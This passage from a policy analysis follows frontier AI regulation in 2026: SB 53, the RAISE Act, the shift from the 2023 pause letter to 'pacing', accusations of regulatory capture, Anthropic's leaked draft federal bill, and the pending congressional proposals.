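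SB 53 does not protect warnings to the public, which gave the letter its name. An employee who thinks a model could cause a catastrophe is protected when telling the attorney general or a federal agency, but not when telling a newspaper. The new protections also cover only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who comes across a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, a limit the signatories had complained about.

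### What SB 53 made binding

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

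Voluntary practice seems to have prepared the way for SB 53. The leading labs had published frameworks since 2023, so the legislature was mostly asking them to continue, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. But exactly a year before signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Of the two bills' requirements, the ones that became law were those large labs already followed. Newsom objected to SB 1047 because it focused on the size of models instead of how people used them, so the labs' frameworks may have had little to do with the veto, though they may have made the milder bill look sufficient.

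A lab can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic went further in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. When it dropped its commitment to pause two months later, it was changing a policy it had not presented as its framework under the law.

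In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with High cyber abilities, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine under the law has been widely reported. The group could allege a legal violation, where before 2026 it could only have called OpenAI inconsistent, but whether OpenAI had broken the law still depended on the wording of a document that OpenAI had written.

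The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine would not change the decision of the lab in the earlier example, which saves $20 million by skipping a month of safety tests, even if the lab were certain to be caught. The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

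New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office to oversee the labs. A revenue threshold largely exempts small companies from such laws, although Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether it spares them the burden.

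### From a pause to pacing

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for an immediate pause. In their July 2026 statement, lab employees asked only for the means to slow down if that became necessary, Nolan reported. Amodei's September essay called for slower progress right away, and he followed it at the end of November with proposals for a law. The table compares the four.

| | 2023 letter | July 2026 statement | Amodei, September 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
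|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What should slow** | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Automated AI development, if necessary | Improvement in what models can do | The same, and the use of much stronger models to build their successors |
| **When and for how long** | Immediately, for at least six months | No date or length | Now, with no fixed length | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before such a model can help build the next |
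| **Does frontier training stop?** | Yes | Not yet | No | No, unless the government blocks a dangerous model |
| **Who must take part** | All labs | Labs and governments | Labs in democracies first, then other countries | All frontier labs, by law |
| **Who checks** | Independent outside experts | Tools that do not exist yet | Embedded evaluators | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |
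| **If labs do not cooperate** | Governments impose a moratorium | Not specified | Governments require it | The law compels them |

The largest loss between 2023 and 2026 was a clear limit. Anyone could have checked whether a lab had trained a model stronger than GPT-4 and how many months had passed, but "pacing" has no such test except in the November proposal for a waiting period. The labs endorsed pacing in equally vague terms. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response to the employees, which was that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz supported the employees' statement anyway, arguing that governments and companies that wait for an emergency before preparing would have to use much worse methods.

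The labs kept, and in some ways strengthened, the 2023 pause letter's demands for outside checks and government authority. Its signatories wanted independent experts to audit shared safety rules and new regulators to oversee powerful AI. Amodei's November proposals would make testing mandatory and let the government block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. The letter's critics probably would not have expected the head of a leading lab to propose this much.

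In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was little to do with the extra time. He said the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a good argument about alignment research, since researchers can find faults in today's models that earlier ones could not have had, but it is less convincing about institutions. The letter had asked labs to use the pause to agree on safety rules and set up audits, and neither required a more dangerous model. More than three years later, Amodei proposed starting much of that work.

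In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The 2023 letter explicitly did not ask for a halt to all AI development either. But it did ask labs to stop training the largest models for a while, which pacing does not require.

A waiting period slows a lab down much less than a pause. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 180 days, and each new model makes its research 50% faster than the last one did. If the lab must wait 90 days before using the new model for research, it does about 17% less research in that cycle. If it waits 14 days, it loses less than 3%. The lab can keep training and selling models throughout.

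Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve later ones, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. It also moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. The two-month delay is a larger concession than the 14-day wait, but both come from Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready to train the model in November.

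### Capture, hypocrisy or progress

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly called the labs' proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, and said the same of Amodei's November plan. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, explains the suspicion that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

Whether a law would protect the leading lab's position depends on its design. Suppose the leading lab's best model scores 100 on an ability scale and a rival's scores 80. If the law lets every lab improve by at most ten points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead for as long as the law lasts. If it restricts only models that score above 100, the rival can catch up. Amodei wants a law to moderate progress "across the industry", which could mean either. Critics who suspect regulatory capture could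 ask him to specify the second kind.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also argued that the labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down. That is true of a single lab, as Anthropic's delayed training run shows. It is more doubtful for several labs acting together, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust already discourages labs from cooperating on safety. The labs may therefore need a change in the law before they can keep even a voluntary promise to pause together.

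Other critics accept that the labs should slow down but don't want them to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

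Organised critics kept pressing for regulation after the labs made voluntary commitments. Four days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and many others wrote to the Senate. They welcomed the commitments as a step forward but argued that their limits showed the need for mandatory audits and binding government safety standards. Kovvali would predict this response from experienced reformers. The pre-emption model could still be right about politicians and voters, who follow the subject less closely.

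The harshest reply came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

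Some of the signatories want AI to advance faster and others fear that it could end humanity, so it is hard to say what Anthropic would have to do to satisfy them all. The statement is also consistent with the Future of Life Institute's grades, which put Anthropic first, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be safe. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei published his proposals for a law and disclosed the delay. The statement may have prompted him, but Democrats had also just won control of Congress, and he had promised further steps in September.

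Olson reported the distrust at length but was more hopeful about the September agreement. Getting Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to agree on anything was, in Olson's view, "a huge leap forward" for people who wanted regulation. Now that the labs say a law is needed, they can't easily tell Congress that rules are unnecessary, though they can still argue for weak ones.

### Anthropic's draft bill

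In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). On 16 October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found the draft weaker in several ways than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July.

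- Outside evaluators would have to assess the labs, but could certify themselves as qualified.
- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.
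- The department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

The draft also had better provisions than FRONTIER on security and on AI that automates research. But overall it could have replaced state laws with a federal law that was hard to use and hard to strengthen. A company can support regulation in general and still use a particular bill to prevent stricter rules. The simple pre-emption model leaves out this possibility because its firms face a choice between one law and none.

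Hashim also offers a more sympathetic explanation. The Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic, so the company had reason to fear officials with broad powers. That would explain why it wanted a court to decide, but not why evaluators should certify themselves.

The backlash against its leaked AI bill put Anthropic on the defensive (Gold 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Within days the company promised revisions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, who quotes safety advocates who were "viscerally angry". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the language on state laws had not been precise enough, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to have gone into the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable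 and Troubling*, was not satisfied. Lawmakers treat a company's draft as what the company is asking for, so a weak draft can lower their ambitions even if the company would accept more.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models through a "well-defined administrative process", and should conduct the tests or license the testers. Both proposals are stronger than what the draft contained, though he still wanted to prevent arbitrary decisions by officials. Critics had objected to the draft's provisions on both points, so this is one of the clearer signs that they changed a lab's position on law. The change is still only in words, and the test will be whether Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for the stronger version.

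### Where the federal bills stand

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

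- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside labs and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

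None of the three would override stronger state laws. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The summer's incidents and the midterm elections probably contributed more to this change than the labs did.

Democrats will control both houses from January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. The experts Stanton interviewed disagreed about whether enough Republicans would vote to do so. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have also had a chilly reception outside his company. The White House has used its own authority to give frontier developers until 31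 December to hire outside safety auditors. It could drop that requirement without asking Congress.

OpenAI's response to the revised FRONTIER Act may show what the company wanted from a federal law. Rubio-Licht noted that OpenAI backed the bill in September for its outside evaluators. At the time, the bill would also have freed OpenAI from state laws such as SB 53. The revised version would not, so OpenAI will have to decide whether it still supports the evaluators without that benefit.
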